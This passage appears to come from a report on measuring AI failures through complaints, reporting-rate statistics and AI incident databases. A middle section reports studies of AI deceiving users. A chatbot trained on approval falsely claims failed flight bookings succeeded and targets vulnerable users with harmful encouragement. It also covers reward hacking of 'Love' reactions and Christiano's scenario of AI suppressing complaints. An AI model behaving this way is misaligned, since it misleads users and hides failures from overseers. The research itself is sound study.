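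The observation period starts at the first report, but that report does not count towards *M*. Every incident in the records has a first report, so counting it would make residents look more diligent than they are. The analyst also cannot end the period just before the second report, because *M* would then always be zero. Liu and colleagues ended it when the city inspected or repaired the tree, or after a fixed maximum of 100 days in their main analysis.

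The New York data comprised 223,416 requests about street trees, made between June 2017 and June 2020. People reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees. The estimated delay before the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For typical root, sewer and pavement problems, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. At a finer scale, residents of downtown Manhattan reported at three times the rate of residents of Queens. Reporting was faster in places with more people per square mile, higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. The Chicago data comprised more than 900,000 reports to the transport and water departments, and people reported open fire hydrants fastest. As in New York, reporting was faster in denser areas and slower in areas with more Black residents, but some other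 social factors did not have the same direction of effect in both cities.

In New York, the number of reported incidents per tree had a slightly negative relationship with the estimated reporting rate. The neighbourhoods with the most reports per tree were not the ones that reported most readily. Plain counts can therefore mislead researchers who assume, as some earlier ones did, that incidents are equally common everywhere and that more reports mean more willing reporters.

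A simple Poisson model did not fit the New York data well, which is a weakness of the method. Liu and colleagues therefore added a separate share of incidents that receive no duplicate reports, and estimated it at 66%. They also checked their estimates against storms, when the approximate time of the damage is known, and this check makes the estimated delays more believable than the model alone would.

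This method is much harder to apply to rejected job applicants. Hundreds of people may walk past a fallen tree, but only one person receives a rejection, so nobody else can independently report it. A second email from the same applicant reflects their persistence, not the reporting rate. *M* is zero for every incident, so the estimate of λ is zero however many people complain. Liu and colleagues say that the method does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning, where the possible witnesses are likely to talk to each other.

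An analyst could try to get around this by treating the fault as the incident. If a model misreads unusual career histories, every applicant with such a history could complain about the same fault. Somebody would first have to recognise that complaints scattered across many employers concern one fault. Even then, the number of complaints would not show how many people the fault harms. A fault that harms 100 people a day, 1% of whom complain, produces one complaint a day, and so does a fault that harms 10 people a day, 10% of whom complain. Repeat complaints would show only how long such faults go unnoticed.

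### Comparing groups

Even if nobody can learn the reporting rate, it may be possible to answer some questions without it. Dai and colleagues take this approach in proposing aggregated individual reporting as a way to evaluate AI systems in use. People report bad experiences with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

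Unlike an ordinary complaints office, a system for detecting failures combines the reports it receives. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that resulted from its complaint database, although academics have found troubling patterns in it. Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to find patterns across reports. A single report means little there, so staff look for side effects that turn up unusually often after a particular vaccine.

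Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn this into a statistical test for groups that suffer more than their share of harm. A group's over-representation is its share of the reports divided by its share of everyone the system made decisions about. If women over 55 make up 10% of a bank's applicants and 20% of the people who report a problem, their over-representation is 2. The test raises an alarm when there is strong enough statistical evidence that a group's over-representation exceeds a threshold, β, which the administrator chooses.

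Over-representation could reflect more harm or more willingness to report. To deal with this, the researchers define a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of real failures, for a group or for everyone. The relative risk of a group is its failure rate divided by the average failure rate. By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation equals the rate at which its members report divided by the rate at which everyone reports, and it follows that

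over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio)

If the administrator assumes that the last term is at most *b*, then a group whose over-representation is at least β must have a relative risk of at least β/*b*. In the researchers' example, no group's ratio is more than 25% above the average, so *b* is 1.25. A group with an over-representation of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so the system fails its members at least 40% more often than it fails the average person.

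The overall reporting rate cancels out, so it does not matter whether one failure in ten or one in ten thousand leads to a report, as long as groups do not differ too much in their willingness to report. But the administrator does not learn the failure rate itself. A model that fails 30% of people in every group would never set off the alarm. Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on a group's actual failure rate, but the bound requires assumptions about how often the group makes true and false reports compared with the average person, and complaint data cannot supply those.

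The test can also miss the people it is meant to find. Suppose a group makes up 10,000 of 100,000 applicants, and the model fails 4% of the group but 2% of applicants overall. The group then suffers 400 of the 2,000 failures. If people report 10% of failures on average but this group reports only 5%, it sends 20 of the 200 reports. That is 10% of the reports from 10% of the applicants, an over-representation of 1, so the test does not flag the group even though the model fails its members at twice the average rate. The bound is still correct, because it applies only to groups that the test flags, but an administrator who takes the lack of a flag as reassurance will be wrong. Such under-reporting is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found slower reporting in poorer neighbourhoods. Conversely, if a group suffers average harm but reports twice as readily, an administrator who has set *b* at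 1.25 will wrongly conclude that the system treats it badly.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator will want to check after each one. An ordinary significance test doesn't suit this, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call a betting-style test. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from a certain group. If the group makes up 10% of applicants and β is 2, the odds are set so that the gambler breaks even on average when 20% of reports come from the group. With a moderate stake, a report from the group might multiply the gambler's money by 1.4, and any other report by 0.9. If 40% of reports come from the group, the money grows by about 10% per report on average.

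A gambler facing fair or unfavourable odds has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290, however long the game lasts. The administrator can therefore check the money as often as they like and raise the alarm when it reaches $290. With one gambler for each of 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%. The researchers used these numbers in their first trial. The full method also adjusts the stake as reports come in.

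For that trial they ran the test on old VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors now know the risk is highest in young men. At β = 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, which corresponds to 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. At β = 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports.

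This is a good result, but the researchers ran the test after the fact, on a side effect they already knew to look for. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from manufacturers and health professionals, and hardly any AI system has an equivalent. The figure of 61 also depends partly on the chance order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting-style test flagged some group within the first 100 reports in only about 80 of those orders.

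Their second trial, which is closer to embedded AI, used 2019 data on about 183,000 people who were denied mortgages by three large US lenders. The harm was a denial despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the 115 groups were combinations of race, sex and age. No reporting system existed for these applicants, so the researchers simulated one. In one version, 90% of the denied applicants with healthy finances sent a report, compared with 10% of those who were struggling. Another version reversed these rates, so most reports came from people the lenders had better reason to refuse.

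At β = 1.2, the betting-style test needed an average of 638 reports in the favourable version and 403 in the reversed one. In both, the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7, so even fairly misleading reports led the test to a group that really was at higher risk. At β = 1.8, the averages rose to 16,425 and 4,629 reports. The mortgage problem was harder than the vaccine one because the disparities and groups were smaller and some complaints had no merit.

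In the simulation, an applicant's willingness to report depended on their finances, and not directly on their race, age or sex. This assumption was generous, because a group that distrusts banks, or has learned that complaining is useless, might report far less than its finances would suggest, and the simulation did not test that case.

### How long would an alarm take?

A low reporting rate slows the comparison between groups but does not bias it. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a month and 2,000 of them (2%) are failures. The table shows how long an administrator would wait for 61 complaints, the number in the vaccine case, and for 638, the average in the favourable version of the mortgage trial, assuming that every complaint reaches the same administrator.

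| Reporting rate | Complaints a month | Wait for 61 | Wait for 638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (median in drug safety) | 120 | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| 2.7% (invented chatbot) | 54 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 0.2% (invented scorer, if people complain about the outcome alone) | 4 | 15 months | 13 years |
| 0.01% (invented scorer) | 0.2 | 25 years | 266 years |

The figure of 61 comes from a different problem, in which young men were very heavily over-represented, so an AI system with a milder disparity would need a higher number. The waits in the last row are therefore rough and probably too short, but their exact length hardly matters because no company uses the same scoring model for 25 years. Each replacement may have different faults, in which case complaints about the old model would be poor evidence about the new one.

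The third row is more hopeful. This test needs only a person's group and the fact that they complained, so it can use complaints about rejections from people who didn't know a model was involved. A regulator that pooled such complaints from ten similar deployers of the same model could cut the 15 months to about six weeks.

### When fewer complaints become the goal

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to change the number of complaints. Many organisations do try to reduce it, reasonably, because fewer complaints should mean fewer failures. But a manager whose bonus depends on the count can also lower it by making it harder to complain, for example by hiding the contact form, which is usually cheaper than repairing the model.

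The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme form of this in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep those that score well. Christiano contrasts such goals, like reducing reported crime, with what people really want, like preventing crime. In his scenario, law enforcement at first reduces complaints and makes people feel safer. As its methods become more powerful, it does this by "hiding information about law enforcement failures, suppressing complaints", and manipulating citizens. People correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures, until the systems become too complicated for them to understand.

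This argument is about the future, and the essay offers no experiment or data to support it. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that the median expectation was instead that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected that the halfway stage looked unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo this kind of manipulation, and people who could no longer do so would soon lose control altogether. Christiano also thought that most ways of corrupting a measurement would leave early hints that a weaker AI could recognise. However, a complaints process is easier to corrupt than the cameras and other sensors under discussion, since a company can close one without deceiving anybody.

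Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower claim in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied what a chatbot learns when its training rewards user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

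One of their four settings resembles embedded AI because users cannot see the failure. For example, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, its ratings improved even though the booking still failed. It often told users that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

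In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and the researchers made only 2% of them "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful. The chatbot learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked average ratings or a random sample of a few dozen conversations would probably find nothing wrong. The harmed users would be the least likely to complain, because they liked the answers.

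The obvious remedies worked poorly. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking. This is harder to detect because travellers who lack a ticket will eventually find out and complain, while those persuaded to stay at home have no reason to.

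Williams and colleagues used only simulated users. They chose settings in which they expected trouble, instructed the simulated users to reward it, and concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The models were small, although Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to conceal failures when users reward concealment, but not how often real users do so. The models were also trained on ratings of conversations, not on a count of formal complaints. The claim that a scoring model would suppress complaints is still an inference from these results.

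Later work with real users found milder effects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions. These are hearts that users can attach to messages, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the one with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts. Its tone became more cheerful, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests. When the researchers pushed the incentive too far, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". This is much milder than lying about a flight, but it is the same kind of failure, as was the flattery that thumbs-up ratings helped to produce in GPT-4o.

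A team working on chatbots in public use reached a similar view in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). Users often gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to give long answers instead of asking questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The team decided not to train directly on these ratings and used them as one of several scores for choosing between possible answers.

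Ratings were more useful when no one was training on them. Before using hearts as a reward, Han and colleagues built a model to predict them and tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live reactions. The model is therefore good at forecasting how many hearts a new version will get, but a version could get more hearts and still be worse at answering questions.

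## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Someone who gets nowhere with a company's complaints office may go to a journalist or a lawyer instead. AI incident databases collect cases that become public this way. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The databases could make up for some of the lost complaints because they bring together failures at many deployers, but they can include a case only after it has become news or something close to it.

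### How a case gets in

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on reports that people submit. Human editors check each report and combine those about the same event. Reports can describe alleged harms or near misses, so a case can enter the database before a court has ruled on it. The database has no fixed test of what counts as AI, and its editors accept or reject reports under rules that grow as new cases arrive.

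A small group of people sends most of the crowdsourced reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, about 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors read about an incident and submit the article.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has largely automated the collection of AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events it classifies as irrelevant. A larger one then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. A hazard is an event that could plausibly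 lead to harm but hasn't yet. The models repeat these steps on the individual articles, and if most articles get a different label from the event, the event takes that label. Finally, a model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the collection to determine whether to merge them. Out of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, the monitor keeps between 10 and 30 (the OECD gives both figures).

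The independent AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) collection has a wider scope, so a scheme like Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, fits there more easily than in a database limited to AI.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AIID's records by type of risk, cause and severity, and does not look for cases itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two experts and eight models each classified the same ten incidents. The experts agreed only modestly on the severity of harm, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the experts' joint verdict about as closely as the experts had agreed with each other. On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team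 rewrote the instructions, the best model reached the human standard, but it was tested on the same ten incidents that the team had used to improve the instructions. For now, the labels are probably usable for broad categories but not for fine distinctions of severity.

In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker covered 1,600 incidents, according to its *How is AI harming us?*, and entry numbers in the AI Incident Database reach at least 1836.

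The OECD's total is about ten times larger, but much of the difference comes from how its monitor counts. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. Some entries also have little to do with an AI system failing. On 10 November 2026, the monitor recorded the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident, and Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese data-centre components as a hazard.

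All four collections depend heavily on journalism. The OECD plans to accept direct submissions and add court rulings, and some AIID contributors already send legal filings, research and social media posts. First-hand accounts from the organisations involved are scarce. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found too little reporting by the developers and users of AI, who are the people most likely to hold the logs.

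### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters. A harm must occur and be detectable (detection), someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution), and a record of it must survive (recording). The record must then reach someone who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

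The early stages are similar to those at which a complaint can get lost, but a database entry requires more people to cooperate. At several stages, a case is more likely to get through if the harm is visible, the victim is articulate and speaks English, journalists find the subject interesting, and the company has no strong reason to keep quiet. These advantages multiply, so the overall difference can be large even if no single stage looks very unfair. For example, if one kind of harm is half as likely as another to pass each of six stages, it is 1/64 as likely to end up in the database.

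Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents into three groups by their chance of being included in a database. Incidents with a high chance are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, such as a fatal self-driving car crash or a shocking chatbot reply that spreads online. The moderate group includes algorithmic bias revealed by a lawsuit or an academic survey. Slow and diffuse harm has a low chance. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

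The model that ranked a qualified job applicant 212th belongs in the low group. The applicant cannot detect the harm, so the case fails at the first filter unless the employer or supplier is looking for such errors. Even if the applicant suspects the software, neither company has much reason to publish the ranking, which may survive in the supplier's logs, and one rejection is not a news story. The definition of an incident would be the easiest filter to pass, since the AIID accepts allegations.

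A lawsuit can move such a system up a group, as Derek Mobley's did for Workday. The AIID also has an entry for the claim that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants, but only one, no matter how many employers used the tools. It has one entry for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and one for scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get a Florida couple to pay a fake vet's bill. Counting entries therefore gives the Discord bans and the scam the same weight.

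### What the records contain

Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, publishes a summary of the new entries every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026, compared with 109, 108 and 101 in the three preceding quarters. The table combines a few of Atherton's headings for the two latest batches, and the categories differ slightly between the two summaries.

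| Main theme of the entry | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, official and journalistic documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
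| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 | 11 |
| Policing, public services and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Deepfakes are most common in the fraud, political content and sexual image categories, which make up 44% of the two batches. The chatbot category makes up another 8%. Any embedded AI is mostly in the last two rows, which together hold 9% of the entries. Even there, many cases had an unusually visible result. For example, facial recognition led to several wrongful arrests, and people who are arrested know that something has happened to them.

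Other counts give deepfakes an even larger share. In an analysis by the news site Cybernews, 179 of the AIID's 346 cases for 2025 involved deepfakes (TechRound, 2026). The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all incidents, and 57% of incidents in 2025, to malicious actors. Most of the malicious cases (329 of 426) were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. These figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, so they predate the tracker's latest additions. According to the initiative's timeline, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the incidents.

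Most of these records are about people using AI to do harm, and few are about an organisation's AI quietly failing. Unlike a misjudged applicant, a fraud victim can see money leaving their account, and the police or a bank may tell them that the video was fake. Even then, victims often don't know whose software the criminal used. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

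Atherton warns readers not to treat the clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The summer batch has many entries from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election videos led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Some of the self-driving car cases also came from more systematic searches. These searches found incidents that the international press had largely ignored, which improved the database but made its trends harder to interpret. Old cases also continue to enter the database, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 that appears in the summer batch.

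The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) divides the reports in the OECD's own collection into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It then sorts the themes by whether their share of the coverage is growing, coming and going, or declining. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a wave of stories about fake videos can reduce another theme's share even if journalists write as many articles about it as before. The OECD therefore presents the results as patterns in media coverage. Regulators can use them to see which harms the public is hearing about, but it would be a mistake to move inspectors away from a theme because its share is declining.

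### Fewer reports of discrimination

Booth reports that the number of incidents involving discrimination fell in 2025, by the MIT tracker's classification. AI systems may have become fairer, since developers know much more about bias than they did ten years ago and many employers have lawyers who worry about it. But the decline is weak evidence of this, for several reasons.

The AI Incident Database's search tool lists only 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation across all years and countries, so a few more or fewer lawsuits can change the trend. The latest year is also likely to be the least complete, and discrimination cases may be especially slow to appear because gathering evidence from many people takes time. Some of the apparent decline in other charts reflects shares rather than counts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that unfair discrimination has made up a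 shrinking share of its "Discrimination and Toxicity" category since 2020, while exposure to toxic content has made up a growing share. Discrimination's share could shrink even if the number of discrimination incidents did not fall.

Journalists may also have lost interest in older AI technologies. Mengesha and colleagues say that an incident is more likely to get into a database if it is novel or involves a fashionable subject. The fiftieth hiring model that marks women down is less likely to be reported than the first, even if it affects more people. As a technology becomes routine, companies also stop announcing it and build it into ordinary software, which makes it harder to connect a bad outcome with AI. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AIID. Incidents with deepfake video have since outnumbered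 all three combined, although the older technologies are still in use.

This argument is plausible, but the fall in reports could reflect either less discrimination or a loss of interest, so testing the argument would require a separate measure of discrimination. For example, outside tests could check whether hiring models treat groups more equally each year. If the tests found no improvement, loss of interest would be the better explanation.

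The number of incidents reported to a database could fall even as more people are harmed. Suppose, as an invented example, that hiring models score 10 million applicants in one year and treat 2% of them unfairly, and that one unfair decision in 20,000 reaches a database. That makes 200,000 unfair decisions and 10 entries. The next year the models treat only 1% unfairly, but employers use them on 30 million people, and journalists lose interest, so only one case in 50,000 reaches the database. There are now 300,000 unfair decisions and 6 entries. Reports have fallen by 40%, the number of people harmed has risen by half, and each applicant's risk has halved. An advocate of the technology could cite the lower risk and a critic could cite the larger number of people harmed, but the database contains neither figure.

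### The missing denominator

AI incident databases can't be used to calculate how often AI fails, because nobody has a total for how many times AI systems are used or make decisions. The AI Incident Database contrasts this with aviation, where analysts can divide deaths by the miles passengers travel. Companies rarely disclose how many people a scoring model assessed, and an employer may not know how often its suppliers' software uses AI.

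The OECD calculates its incident rate relative to AI news, which it can count. In a conference talk in January, OECD (2026) said that the number of reported incidents was growing but that their rate relative to all AI events in the news was stable. By November the OECD described them on the monitor's front page as falling as a share of AI news. This is a sensible check on whether the media are just writing more about AI. But AI news includes product launches, share prices and elections, so heavy coverage of a new model would lower the ratio without making any system safer.

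Mengesha and colleagues try to measure harm relative to exposure. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. The trend is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but at greater risk, and "receding" if neither exposure nor risk is rising. When the evidence is too poor to choose, the analyst is supposed to say so.

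In their worked example, they count how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in conversations with Americans seeking support. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. One of the 2025 entries summarised a statement by OpenAI about its users, and another assessed harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. These two entries raised the estimated number of harmful conversations for 2025 to between 10,000 and 110,000, so the number of entries was almost unrelated to the number of harms.

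For a better estimate, the researchers started with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied it by estimates of how many Americans use any chatbot, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to estimate that 2.4 million of these conversations were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by about two thirds, but the harmful share fell from roughly 60% to 33%, so they classified the trend as mitigating. When they simulated errors of up to a factor of two, the trend was still mitigating 59% of the time and unclear 32% of the time.

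The result is useful, but nearly all of it comes from one company's figures. The researchers assumed that other chatbots had the same share of vulnerable users and handled them equally well, and they applied a figure from October 2025 to both years. The incident databases supplied only a minimum, far below the estimates. Mengesha and colleagues accept that such minimums usually have little effect on the classification.

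An analyst who tried the same thing with hiring models would get stuck much earlier. OpenAI chose to publish its figures after widespread publicity about suicides, but no supplier of hiring software has been under similar pressure to disclose how many applicants its models score or how often they are wrong. The analyst would probably have to answer "unclassifiable", though a regulator would then at least know what data to ask for.

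### What happens when reporting is compulsory?

A law can require companies to report failures even if no journalist covers them. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems (in most cases the developers) to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include discrimination by a hiring model. The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, 10 if someone has died and two in the most widespread cases.

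Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that make a system high-risk. Under the proposal, they would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. If the rules took effect on those dates, the supplier of a hiring model found to be faulty in December 2026 would have no duty to report it then.

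Other reporting duties are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and companies do not have to make their reports public. In Europe, the reports will go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Australia may go further. The OECD monitor records that in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, the government announced an AI regulator that would require rapid incident reports.

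These laws all help mainly with disclosure, the fourth filter. A company can no longer keep quiet about a failure it knows of. But the reporting deadline in Article 73 runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so somebody has to notice it first. A provider that has never compared how its model ranks men and women has nothing to report, and might reasonably fear that checking would create a legal obligation. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data about how those systems perform in use. How well it works will depend on what providers choose to measure, since the Act prescribes no method.

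Medical devices provide a test of compulsory reporting, because American manufacturers have had to report problems with them for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may also send in reports. Conditions for detecting and reporting failures are much better than in hiring, because the device has a name and a manufacturer, and trained staff use it.

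Medical device reports to the FDA still contain little information about AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that contain machine learning and judged that 108 (25%) might be related to the AI (*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, 2024). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system was not adequate for judging their safety (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025).

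This is unsurprising, because the form was designed for equipment that breaks. A nurse can report that a pump has stopped or a screen has gone blank, but when software misses a tumour on a scan, the device appears to work normally. The mistake may be discovered a year later, when the patient falls ill, and the radiologist may attribute it to human error or to a tumour that was too small to see. In that case, nobody files a report about the software. The FDA also warns that MAUDE cannot show how common a problem is, partly because it does not record how often each device is used. Compulsory reporting has produced more first-hand reports for medical devices than any of the AI databases have collected, but it has not given people a way to recognise wrong outputs or supplied the usage figures needed to calculate failure rates.

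### Combining several kinds of report

Several groups have proposed collecting incident reports through more than one channel. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They also want insurers to pool the data they get from policyholders. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggest a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and a channel through which engineers and whistleblowers could send details anonymously.

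The case for combining these sources is that different people know about different failures. Compulsory reports cover serious problems that a company has recognised. An engineer may know about a smaller problem that the company does not regard as an incident or would rather not discuss. Affected people can describe consequences that neither the company nor the engineer has seen, and aggregating their reports could reveal patterns even when each report looks trivial. Insurers would hear about expensive failures that companies settled privately, but only if somebody made a claim.

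The overlap between the channels would also help estimate how many faults neither one records. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with lists of patients. If companies report 100 separate AI faults, citizens report 60, and 15 appear on both lists, then citizens found 15% of the faults that companies knew about. If citizens found the same share of all faults, the total is 60 ÷ 0.15, or 400. The two lists contain 145 different faults between them, so 255 would be missing from both.

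The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, and they probably would not be. A dramatic failure is more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Faults that neither companies nor citizens can notice, which include many failures of embedded AI, would not affect the overlap. The 400 is therefore better read as an estimate of the faults that someone could have reported. Matching the two lists would also be hard, because an engineer and a rejected applicant would describe the same fault very differently.

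Another idea in Carnegie Mellon's slides is to keep a catalogue of AI systems before anything goes wrong, which does not depend on reports of harm. If each entry also included how many people the system assesses, analysts would have a rough denominator. A researcher could also use the catalogue to pick a hiring model to examine without waiting for a rejected applicant to suspect it.

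## Does telling people that AI was used bring complaints back?

A public catalogue of AI systems would help researchers, but few rejected job applicants would think to consult one. Several governments therefore require notice, which means telling a person directly that an organisation used, or will use, an automated system in a decision about them. Lawmakers often combine notice with a duty to give reasons, a right to contest the decision and a public register of systems. Each of these four measures fixes a different step between a person being harmed and someone reporting it.

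| Duty | Step it repairs | What it leaves broken |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Attributing a bad result to the system | The person still can't tell whether the result was wrong |
| Reasons | Noticing the failure | The person can check the facts, but not how much weight the model gave them |
| Right to contest | Finding a channel | People don't use it unless they suspect a mistake |
| Public register | Attribution, for people who look; linking complaints about the same model | Few affected people ever see it |

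In the invented example from earlier, a scoring model failed 10,000 people and its operator received one complaint. If telling people that AI was used raised the share who attributed the failure to the system from 5% to the chatbot's 90%, the operator would receive 18 complaints. A better complaint channel alone would bring two or three. Telling people and also giving reasons good enough to raise the share who noticed the failure from 10% to 60% would bring 108. Adding the better channel to both would bring 270, as many as the chatbot's operator received. Telling people has the largest single effect in this example, but only if they receive the notice, read it and remember it when the rejection arrives.

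### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-documented attempt is New York City's Local Law 144, a law on hiring software that was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city enacted it in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of rule-making and two delays.

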